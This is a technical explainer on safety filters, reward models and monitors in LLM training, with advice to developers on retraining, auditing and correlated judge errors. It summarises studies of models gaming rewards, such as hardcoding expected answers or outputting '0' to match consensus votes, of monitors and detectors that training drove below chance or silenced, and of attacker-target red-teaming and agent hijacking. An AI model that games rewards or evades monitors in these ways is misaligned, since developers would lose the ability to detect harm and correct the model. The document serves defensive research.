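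The convergence condition also requires the predictor's influence to be weak and smooth, which Farina and Perdomo call "patently false in practice". In safety training, the filter's influence on the model is deliberate, and in reinforcement learning its strength depends on the KL penalty. At the weakest penalty in the earlier KL example, raising one answer's reward by 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the other answers by 148, so a small change to the filter can produce very different training data.

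Cut-offs also cause sudden jumps. In the example with hard labels, scores of 0.1 and 1 are both stable, and the starting score determines which one the filter reaches. The loop could also cycle. If the filter rejects some kind of output, the model stops writing it, the next filter has no examples of it and accepts it, and the model may then start writing it again. The theory allows for such a cycle but doesn't show that it happens in real safety training.

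Another assumption is that deploying the same filter always produces the same data. This fails if developers keep training the latest version of the model, because its weights still carry the effects of earlier filters. The assumption is closer to true if they start from the same original model each round.

The example also treats each kind of output separately. A real filter uses the same weights for all of them, so human labels for one kind can change its scores for similar kinds. This could correct a blind spot sooner, or make the filter reject harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones.

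Most of these results assume unlimited data in every round. With a limited sample, errors from earlier rounds carry over into later ones. Gao and colleagues simulated strong feedback and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the stable point. Intervals based on the first retrained predictor contained it only 4% of the time, while intervals from round 20 that ignored inherited errors contained it 92% of the time. A filter's results after one round of retraining can be a poor guide to where it will settle.

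## Retraining the filter as the model changes

A filter learns from outputs that existed when its developers trained it. Safety training changes what the model writes, so the filter has to judge more and more text unlike its training data. Retraining the filter on the new outputs can help if the labels come from people or another independent source. If the filter labels the outputs itself, its mistakes go into its own training data.

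### How a fixed judge goes out of date

Most experiments on this use reward models, which score answers for quality rather than safety. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern when developers train a language model against a fixed reward model. The language model's scores nearly always rise, but the true quality of its answers rises only for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

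*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether retraining the reward model prevents overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A model with seven billion parameters, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train the language model. The large model never changed, so its scores also served as the measure of true quality.

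In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it no longer collapsed at that distance, though slight overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

### What to carry over between rounds

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of reusing labels and reward models from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Averaging the reward models from every round was no better than using the newest one, although averaging helped more when the reward models were larger.

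The safest starting point for the language model was its original version, before any training against a reward model. When the researchers continued from the latest version instead, it overoptimized in the second round and never recovered. Averaging its weights with those of its earlier starting point improved results steadily but didn't fix the worst runs. Retraining the filter may therefore not repair a model that has already learned to exploit the old filter.

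In the earlier example, a growing pool of old labels slowed the filter's correction because the filter had made most of them. Pooling worked here because all the labels came from the large model that defined true quality.

### Updating the judge at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model at every training step, using mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker picked out a correct solution from the language model's attempts, and another model rewrote it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learned to score the correct version higher. On several mathematics benchmarks, models trained this way did better than those trained with a fixed reward model or a rule-based reward. The gains could be small, such as 0.54% in average accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

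The checker kept the labels reliable. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers it marked correct were correct, though it identified only 63% of all correct answers. That is a good trade-off for choosing training examples, because a missed answer goes unused, while a wrong label trains the reward model on an error.

Safety teams rarely have reference answers, and people can't label outputs at every step. Rewriting safe answers into harmful ones would supply examples quickly, but these might not resemble the harmful text the model writes.

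### One model as writer and judge

In the extreme case, a single network both writes the answers and judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a frozen reward model limits progress because it can't improve along with the model it trains. Over three rounds, they had Llama 2 70B score its own answers, turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The model got better at following instructions and at judging answers, and it beat Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

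These results are now of historical interest. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods did poorly on mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, in which the same model also judges its own judgments. Meta-Rewarding's developers had to correct explicitly for a preference for long answers.

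This arrangement removes the separate safety check. If the network doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it can write the harmful text, approve it and train on it. The same network may also miss the error in its third role.

### When agreement is the reward

A model can also supply its own reward without scoring anything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained on the true answers. On the third, the harder DAPO set, it reached 75% of the improved model's final performance after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse.

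The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, since a model that answers every problem correctly 70% of the time earns 0.7 on average, while one that always answers "0" earns 1.

Later studies found the same failure. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained this way reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its answer to match the consensus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under prolonged training with majority votes. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when its own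 confidence was the reward.

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set (1% of the data was enough), trained only on the easiest third of the problems, or took all the majority votes from the original model before training began. The equivalent collapse in a safety filter is giving every output the same verdict. Successive versions of a filter could agree because they both do this, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

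### Why the early gains are real

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on such unreliable labels works at first. Each training step combines the adjustments from many prompts, so errors that differ from prompt to prompt largely cancel out. Suppose each 0-or-1 reward r has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) · r

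The constant ε has no effect, because this kind of training compares each answer with the average for its prompt. If 20% of rewards are flipped, the expected adjustment is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

The researchers tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how closely the adjustment from wrong labels matched the adjustment from true labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

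| Share of wrong labels | Errors at random | Errors that follow answer length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to measurement error. In the last column, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. When they flipped 31% of the labels, training moved slightly away from the right direction, even though more than two thirds of the labels were still correct. A filter with a blind spot makes this kind of error, because it misjudges similar outputs in the same way.

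In these tests, which covered only short runs, the errors in the majority votes were mostly scattered, but training on true answers still gave better results. After 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 84.5% of test problems when the model was trained on true answers and 77.2% when it was trained on majority votes, up from 74.7% at the start.

Wilson and colleagues also found that votes from a frozen original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one but gave much less of the useful adjustment. This partly conflicts with the stable results that Shafayat and colleagues got from frozen labels. A plausible explanation is that the model learns more per step from fresh labels, while frozen ones are safer over hundreds of steps because the model can't change them.

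### Relabelling one half of the data with the other

The same distinction explains how using a filter to correct its own training labels can improve it. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team relabelled each half of the training data twice, using models trained on the other half. In the first pass, they trained two models per half, one stricter than the other, and marked items as "controversial" when the two models disagreed. In the second, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct remaining errors.

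The second pass raised the four-billion-parameter filter's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on whether the test used prompts or responses and on how it counted controversial items. The score on ToxicChat rose by 3.3 points in the strict setting, but the score on XSTest responses fell by 1.3 points in the loose one.

Relabelling removes scattered errors because a model that treats similar items alike gives them the label most of them already have, as in the earlier medical-advice example. The model also wasn't trained on the other half, so it can't have memorised the errors there.

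Randomly splitting the labels puts the same systematic error in both halves, so neither half can be used to correct the other. When most of the labels for one kind of harm are wrong, a model trained on one half repeats those errors in the other and overturns the correct labels there.

Splitting the training labels by source could help reveal labelling errors. If one group of labellers always marked refusals as harmless and another judged their content, the verdicts of a classifier trained on the second group's labels would differ from the first group's labels, and people could review those cases. This wouldn't reveal an error that both groups made.

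### Training attackers and targets in turns

Some systems also train an attacker, a model that writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with one copy of Llama 3 8B as the attacker and another as the target. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and stayed fixed throughout. *SEAS* then trained the attacker to favour prompts that had produced rejected answers, and the target to favour accepted answers.

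On a fixed test set, the share of successful attacks fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Needless refusals of harmless prompts didn't increase noticeably on XSTest. But each attacker against each target gives a less reassuring picture:

| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| After round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
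| After round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

The final target resisted the original attacker almost completely, but the newest attacker still succeeded 74% of the time. A fixed test set can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against new attacks.

The fixed filter also limits what this process can find. If Llama Guard 2 accepts a harmful answer, the attacker gets no credit for eliciting it, and the target may learn it as a good answer. The paper doesn't name a different classifier for the attack success rates, so those rates probably leave out the same harmful answers.

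*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also updated the filter, in turn with the attacker and the target. The filter's new labels came from a vote of several outside models. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the largest target fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. The filter's accuracy rose steadily, but its test set included only answers on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, which leaves out many of the ambiguous cases where a filter most needs testing.

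Other designs differ in which parts they hold fixed. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) freezes the protected model and trains an attacker against a helper that adds safety instructions to prompts. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. Its attacks stayed varied, while an attacker trained alone converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Varied attacks give a filter better training data, but an independent source still has to label the answers.

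### A filter that changes in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor updates as new threats appear. Security staff confirm each threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and check their labels. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

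The current filter also judges each new batch, to show where it errs. Ming and colleagues found that it tends to reject nearly everything or accept nearly everything when a threat is unfamiliar. They adjust the mix of examples to correct this, and the updated filter was worse when they reversed the adjustment.

The system finds some new threats by measuring how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the filter's training data. It groups the most distant conversations and sends each group for human review once it contains 30. This method suits new topics but can miss the filter's mistakes on conversations similar to its training data, so it can't replace a random audit.

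### Choosing what people label

In each round, people should label a random sample of accepted outputs from every group, sized as in the first audit. They should also label three targeted sets:

- outputs that earned high rewards or became much more common during the last round
- groups of outputs far from anything in the filter's training data
- outputs on which the current filter and its proposed replacement disagree

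*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an automated version of the first search. A language model looks for new ways of gaming the reward, especially in answers that training is reinforcing, and writes penalties for them. The method drops a penalty once the model being trained stops triggering it. Developers shouldn't drop a filter's training examples in the same way, because the filter could stop recognising that behaviour and the model might return to it.

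Before retraining the filter, developers should set aside some of the new human labels from every group for testing. They should also keep near-duplicates of test items out of the training set.

### Keeping old cases and freezing versions

Developers should keep all human labels in the filter's training set, including those on outputs the model no longer writes, unless the written policy has changed. They should record which filter version made each machine label so that they can replace it later. They should train each new filter from the same base model so that errors in the previous filter's weights don't carry over.

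Developers should keep the filter unchanged during each round of model training. If it changes midway, a fall in rejections could come from either the model or the filter. If an audit finds a serious blind spot during the round, it is better to stop, correct the filter and restart from a model version that predates the problem. The new filter should also recheck any previously accepted outputs that will stay in the training data.

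Developers need to freeze each candidate filter before its final test. If a candidate fails and they change it in response, they should test the next one on new labels. After about three rounds, they should keep retraining only if there is evidence that it still improves the filter on human-labelled outputs.

### When to block a release

Developers need to retest the filter on old cases after every update to check that it hasn't forgotten how to handle them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that usually adapted to a new type of attack within two update steps, though some attacks took up to 38. Its developers retested it on familiar prompts after each step, and its median F1 on those prompts was 85% after the final update. Developers should also break this score down by type of harm.

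Developers should run the old and new filters on the same labelled items and look at every verdict that changed. Suppose the new version corrects 20 errors in a group and introduces eight. Its detection rate may be higher, but the eight new errors could all be of one dangerous kind. Small changes also matter when they all go the same way. If six verdicts change, all six would get worse by chance only 1.6% of the time.

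| Test | Result that should block the release |
|---|---|
| Each group in the new human audit | Detection rate below the minimum set in advance, or too few labels to tell |
| Old harmful cases | A serious case that the previous version caught now passes, or several related cases get worse |
| Harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones | False rejects above the limit set in advance |
| Outputs from earlier models and recent attacks | A clear drop in detection, even if the current model rarely writes such text |
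| Languages and formats in use | A clear drop in any of them, even if the average rises |

When a replacement filter's release is blocked, the old filter may still be unsafe to use as a reward. If the old filter has a known blind spot, developers should pause training on the affected outputs or have people label them until a replacement passes.

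## Testing whether the filter is still an independent check

A second check adds protection only if it catches some cases the first misses. Two filters that each catch 95% of harmful outputs are no better together than either is alone if both miss the same 5%. Developers therefore need to measure how much the filters' errors overlap, and to measure it again after training, because training changes which harmful outputs the model still writes.

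### How often two filters miss the same output

When two filters accept the same harmful output, nothing alerts the developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful outputs that the two filters accept. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the filters tend to miss the same outputs. Then

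false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two errors is the chance that both happen minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each error, √(p(1 − p)), gives ρ. Solving for the chance that both happen then gives the formula.

Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful outputs and the other misses 5%. For the 2,000 harmful outputs in the running example, the formula gives:

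| Error correlation | Missed by both | Number of outputs | Share of the better filter's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49 | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 100 | 0% |

The last row shows the maximum possible overlap, since the two filters can't both miss more than the better one misses alone. With these error rates, complete overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.69, not 1. A seemingly moderate correlation of 0.6 would therefore mean that the weaker filter catches almost none of the better filter's misses.

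Two filters' errors can be highly correlated just because both filters are weak on one kind of output. Suppose the first filter's 200 misses and the second filter's 100 misses are all among the 250 harmful pieces of medical advice. The filters miss 80% and 40% of that group. Even if their errors within the group are independent, 80 outputs get past both filters (0.8 × 0.4 × 250), and the correlation over all 2,000 harmful outputs is 0.54. Improving either filter on medical advice would help more than looking for a third filter with unusual errors.

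### Filters from different developers

The obvious way to get independent errors is to choose filters from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged whether the same claims from five datasets were true. To compare families, the researchers took each model's judgment from a probe on its internal activity.

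With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the rate of false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% within the same family). With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35 against 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

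In the three families with more than one model, the first type of probe had an error rate of about 21%, and the correlation fell by 0.07 across families. Under the formula, that drop reduces false agreement by only 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about one percentage point, which is why so little changed. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs of models, so developers learn far more from measuring the pair they intend to use than from checking who made each model.

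Accuracy had a larger effect. Replacing the models' text answers with probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, with the two methods matched on how often they labeled a claim true. Nearly all of that drop came from the probes making fewer errors, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses. On general requests, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

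Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation on general requests to 0.07, but the open models were right only about 66% of the time. By the formula, two judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 4.8% of items. Replacing one with an open model lowers this only to about 3.6%, because the open model errs four times as often. On the safety pairs, a vote of eleven leading and open models did somewhat better than the three leading ones (71.3% against 68.0%).

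### Why adding more judges helps so little

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

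Disagreement between judges can point to errors that only some of them make, but not to errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove shared errors either.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found such an error in judges from four labs. They trained models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge's verdict as the reward. On one dataset, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Two models trained with a majority vote of five judges as the reward stopped giving 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

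### When everything comes from one family

Similarity also biases how a judge scores another model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agreed than their accuracy would produce by chance. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

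The risk is greatest when a filter, the models that labelled its training data and the models that evaluate the result all come from one family, as they partly did for Qwen3Guard. Suppose models in that family don't recognise some kind of harm. The labelling model marks examples of it as harmless, the filter learns to accept them, and the evaluator counts them as safe. A report could then list three checks that all share the same error. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a model whose training data was written by a model related to the judge.

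A filter and a model from different companies may still not be independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models trained on another model's outputs can inherit its way of deciding, so their agreement may not come from independent reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company, but also if both are generally accurate, whichever companies made them.

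Developers should trace where each filter's labels came from, including any model that wrote or corrected them. At least one set of test labels has to come from people. A second filter from the same family can still be useful if those labels show that it catches what the first one misses.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two checkers share some errors without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two checkers both accept both claims, they have agreed on a false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

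Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the method shows without labels that it is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one checker accepted only the false claim. When both do this, their answers are consistent but wrong, and nobody can tell them from correct answers without labels.

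A filter team could write pairs of medical answers that differ only in the dose, one safe and one dangerous. A filter that responds mainly to a reassuring tone would probably accept both, which would reveal the flaw. The writers don't have to record which dose is which, but they must be sure that exactly one is dangerous. Many kinds of harm have no natural opposite like this.

A result near zero is not evidence that two filters are independent, because the method can miss most of the false agreement. For the models' text answers, it proved 71% to 98% of the false agreement in four datasets, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, whose outputs contradicted each other less, the method proved as little as 5% on one dataset.

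People can find more shared errors if they start with the accepted items closest to the cut-off. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, 23% of the tenth closest to the cut-off were shared errors, compared with 10% of a random selection. However, this order puts harmful outputs that both filters accept with confidence last, so it can only supplement a random sample. The study also used fixed claims, and errors may overlap more on outputs from a model that has trained on one filter's verdicts.

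### Why an old test set is not enough

A frozen filter that reads only text gives the same verdict on the same text every time. If it caught 90% of the harmful items in a test set before the model's training, it will catch exactly 90% afterwards, because training changes the model but not the filter or the test set.

Suppose the running example includes a held-out filter that misses 5% of harmful outputs overall and catches 80% of those the training filter accepts. Suppose also that training removes 95% of the harmful outputs the training filter rejects and none of those it accepts.

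| Per 100,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 2,000 | 290 |
| Missed by the training filter | 200 (10%) | 200 (69%) |
| Missed by the held-out filter | 100 (5%) | 43 (15%) |
| Missed by both | 40 (2%) | 40 (14%) |
| Error correlation | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Training has removed most of the harmful outputs. But the training filter now catches only 31% of those that remain, while it still scores 90% on the old test set. If the filter also blocks the outputs it rejects before they reach users, users see 200 harmful outputs both before and after training.

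The held-out filter's miss rate has tripled, although the model never trained on its verdicts and hasn't learned to exploit it. The rate rose because the easy cases have disappeared, and the ones left are harder for both filters. This may explain some of the decline researchers have seen in held-out monitors.

The correlation barely changes even though the share of harmful outputs that both filters miss has risen sevenfold, so a team that reported only the correlation would conclude that nothing had changed.

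### Two studies with different tests

Two experiments from late 2026 appear to disagree about whether a detector survives its use in training. They tested different things.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with prompts that permitted shortcuts such as writing the expected answers into the code. They subtracted a detector's heavily weighted score from the reward, then tested the detector on solutions the model wrote during training. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random shortcut above a random honest solution, which is 0.5 for guessing.

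A simple text detector started at 0.96 and had fallen to 0.14 by step 240, meaning it usually ranked honest solutions as more suspicious than shortcuts. It gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5. Shortcuts had returned to 46% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. A detector that the run hadn't used flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

This collapse didn't happen with every detector. A detector based on features of the finished code still had an AUC of 0.98 after being used as a penalty for 240 training steps, and shortcuts made up only 1.2% of passing solutions. Another, based on the internal activity of a larger model, had an AUC of 0.99 after a shorter run.

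In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems for 720 steps, guided by frozen monitors that read its internal activity. Afterwards they fed 553 existing responses, 278 of which contained cheating, through the trained models and checked which ones the monitors flagged. In the models trained with a reward adjusted by the monitor's score, the monitors still flagged nearly all the cheating responses and raised few false alarms.

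In three runs, the score was part of the training loss, so training directly adjusted the model's weights to lower it. None of the four monitors raised any alarms at their old thresholds in these runs, whether or not the model had gone back to cheating. Yet one monitor still separated cheating passages from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, so a new threshold might have restored its alarms.

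| | Jiang and colleagues | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the test | New solutions from the model in training | The same 553 responses each time |
| What training could change | What the model writes | How the model represents a given text internally |
| Main result | One text detector fell below chance; several others held up | Detection survived reward adjustment but not direct penalties |

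Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that their test doesn't measure detection of the trained models' own new responses. For Jiang and colleagues' text detector, a test on supplied responses would have missed the collapse, because the detector would have given each response the same score as before training.

Supplied responses can provide enough examples of cheating to test the monitors on. In the runs with adjusted rewards, the models almost never cheated, so their new outputs would have contained very few. A thorough test needs both supplied responses and new outputs.

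### Running the test

Developers should save a copy of the model before training, then have the saved and trained versions answer the same prompts. Some prompts should resemble ordinary use, and others should try to elicit harm, because the trained model may otherwise produce too few harmful outputs to measure. Developers should keep the results for the two sets separate. Reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote an output.

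1. Run the filter on a frozen set of labelled examples. A text filter's verdicts should match its earlier ones exactly, and any difference means that someone has changed the filter version, the threshold or the instructions around it. For a monitor that reads internal activity, a difference can also mean that training has changed how the model represents the text. People should check the labels before anyone relies on the score. When the developers of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of their filter, only two thirds were genuine.

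2. Run the filter on new outputs and have people label random samples of what it accepted and what it rejected, in every group. The correction from the first human audit turns these labels into detection rates. The team should also calculate how well the filter's scores rank harmful outputs above harmless ones. If the ranking has held up but the detection rate has fallen, a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking has fallen too, the filter needs new training data or a replacement.

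3. Run the held-out filter on the same outputs and sort them by the two verdicts. In the medical-advice group of the example, about 167 outputs after training would pass the training filter and fail the held-out one, and 160 of those would be harmful. People should read all of them. Another 775 or so would pass both filters, and about 5% of these would be harmful, so 58 random labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

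4. Calculate the error correlation before and after training, for each group that has enough harmful outputs. The report should place it beside both filters' miss rates and the number of harmful outputs per 100,000 that both miss. In the example that number stays at 40. If it had risen to 120, training would have moved harm into a blind spot that the filters share.

The last step needs more harmful examples than teams may expect. If the false agreement rate is 2%, a sample of 100 harmful outputs will contain an average of two that both filters miss, and 13% of such samples will contain none. A confidence interval will show how uncertain an estimate from so small a sample is. Developers can calculate one by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the figures each time.

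A falling correlation can also mislead, because averaging over all the judges can hide a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues created a test in which errors were concentrated among judges with a shared bias. As they added more of these errors, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the calculated number of effective judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but by then only 79% of the decisions with a strong majority were correct.

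### What the filter can still be used for

A filter that no longer gives reliable evidence about a model's safety can still be useful for blocking outputs, and one that blocks outputs well can still be a poor training reward. Developers therefore need to decide separately whether to use a filter for each purpose.

**As a training signal,** the filter has to separate better outputs from worse ones among the model's current outputs. Jiang and colleagues' text detector had an AUC of 0.14, worse than chance, so a penalty based on it falls more heavily on honest work than on shortcuts. The filter in the example has a less obvious problem. After training, it rejects about 90 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones, so 92% of its rejections are mistakes. Another round of preference training or reinforcement learning would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless answers.

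Here too, the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model rarely carried individual errors over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model trained on their own verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Rejections concentrated on one kind of question did spread. Twelve of the 750 training questions asked for a former state's capital that the model knew. Changing the verdicts on those twelve answers from accept to reject raised the model's refusal rate on other former capitals from 5% to 90%. The model refused only 6% to 8% of all questions in either case, so the overall refusal rate did not reveal the change.

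Yue and Vance advise counting a judge's rejections of correct answers by category before training, and the model's refusals by category afterwards. Their results come from short factual questions. They tried a refusal task once, but the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance couldn't tell whether blind spots spread in the same way there. The check still takes little enough effort to be worth doing for a safety filter.

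When the filter blocks live outputs, it has to stop enough harm to justify the harmless answers it withholds. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one curated set of violations but only 54% of attempts to hijack an AI agent with planted instructions, with false-reject rates of 9% and 10% respectively. A team that deploys an agent should judge the filter by the 54% catch rate.

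In the example, the filter blocks about 11 harmless outputs for every harmful one, but it still recognises the openly harmful text that the model has mostly stopped writing, which a user might find a way to elicit again. It is probably better to keep the filter and raise its threshold for groups where nearly all its rejections are mistakes, after checking how much harmful text the higher threshold would miss.

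Also blocking the outputs that the held-out filter flags would stop 160 of the 200 harmful outputs that currently get through. The filter can remain held out as long as nobody uses its verdicts to change the model or choose later training data.

The training filter is weakest as evidence that the model is safe. The model was trained to get fewer rejections from this filter, so a low rejection rate is expected whether or not the model is safe. In the example, the filter's rejections fall by 61%, from 2,780 to about 1,090, while the harm it lets through doesn't change.

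A held-out filter gives better evidence, but only if its detection rate has been measured on the new outputs. If it rejects few outputs and human reviewers have found that it still catches 85% of harmful outputs, the remaining harm is probably small.

Any claim about how much harm remains requires people to label a random sample of the outputs that both filters accepted. By the 3/n rule from the first audit, a claim that less than 0.1% of these outputs are harmful requires about 3,000 labeled outputs, none of them harmful. The claim would cover only the kinds of prompt in the test.
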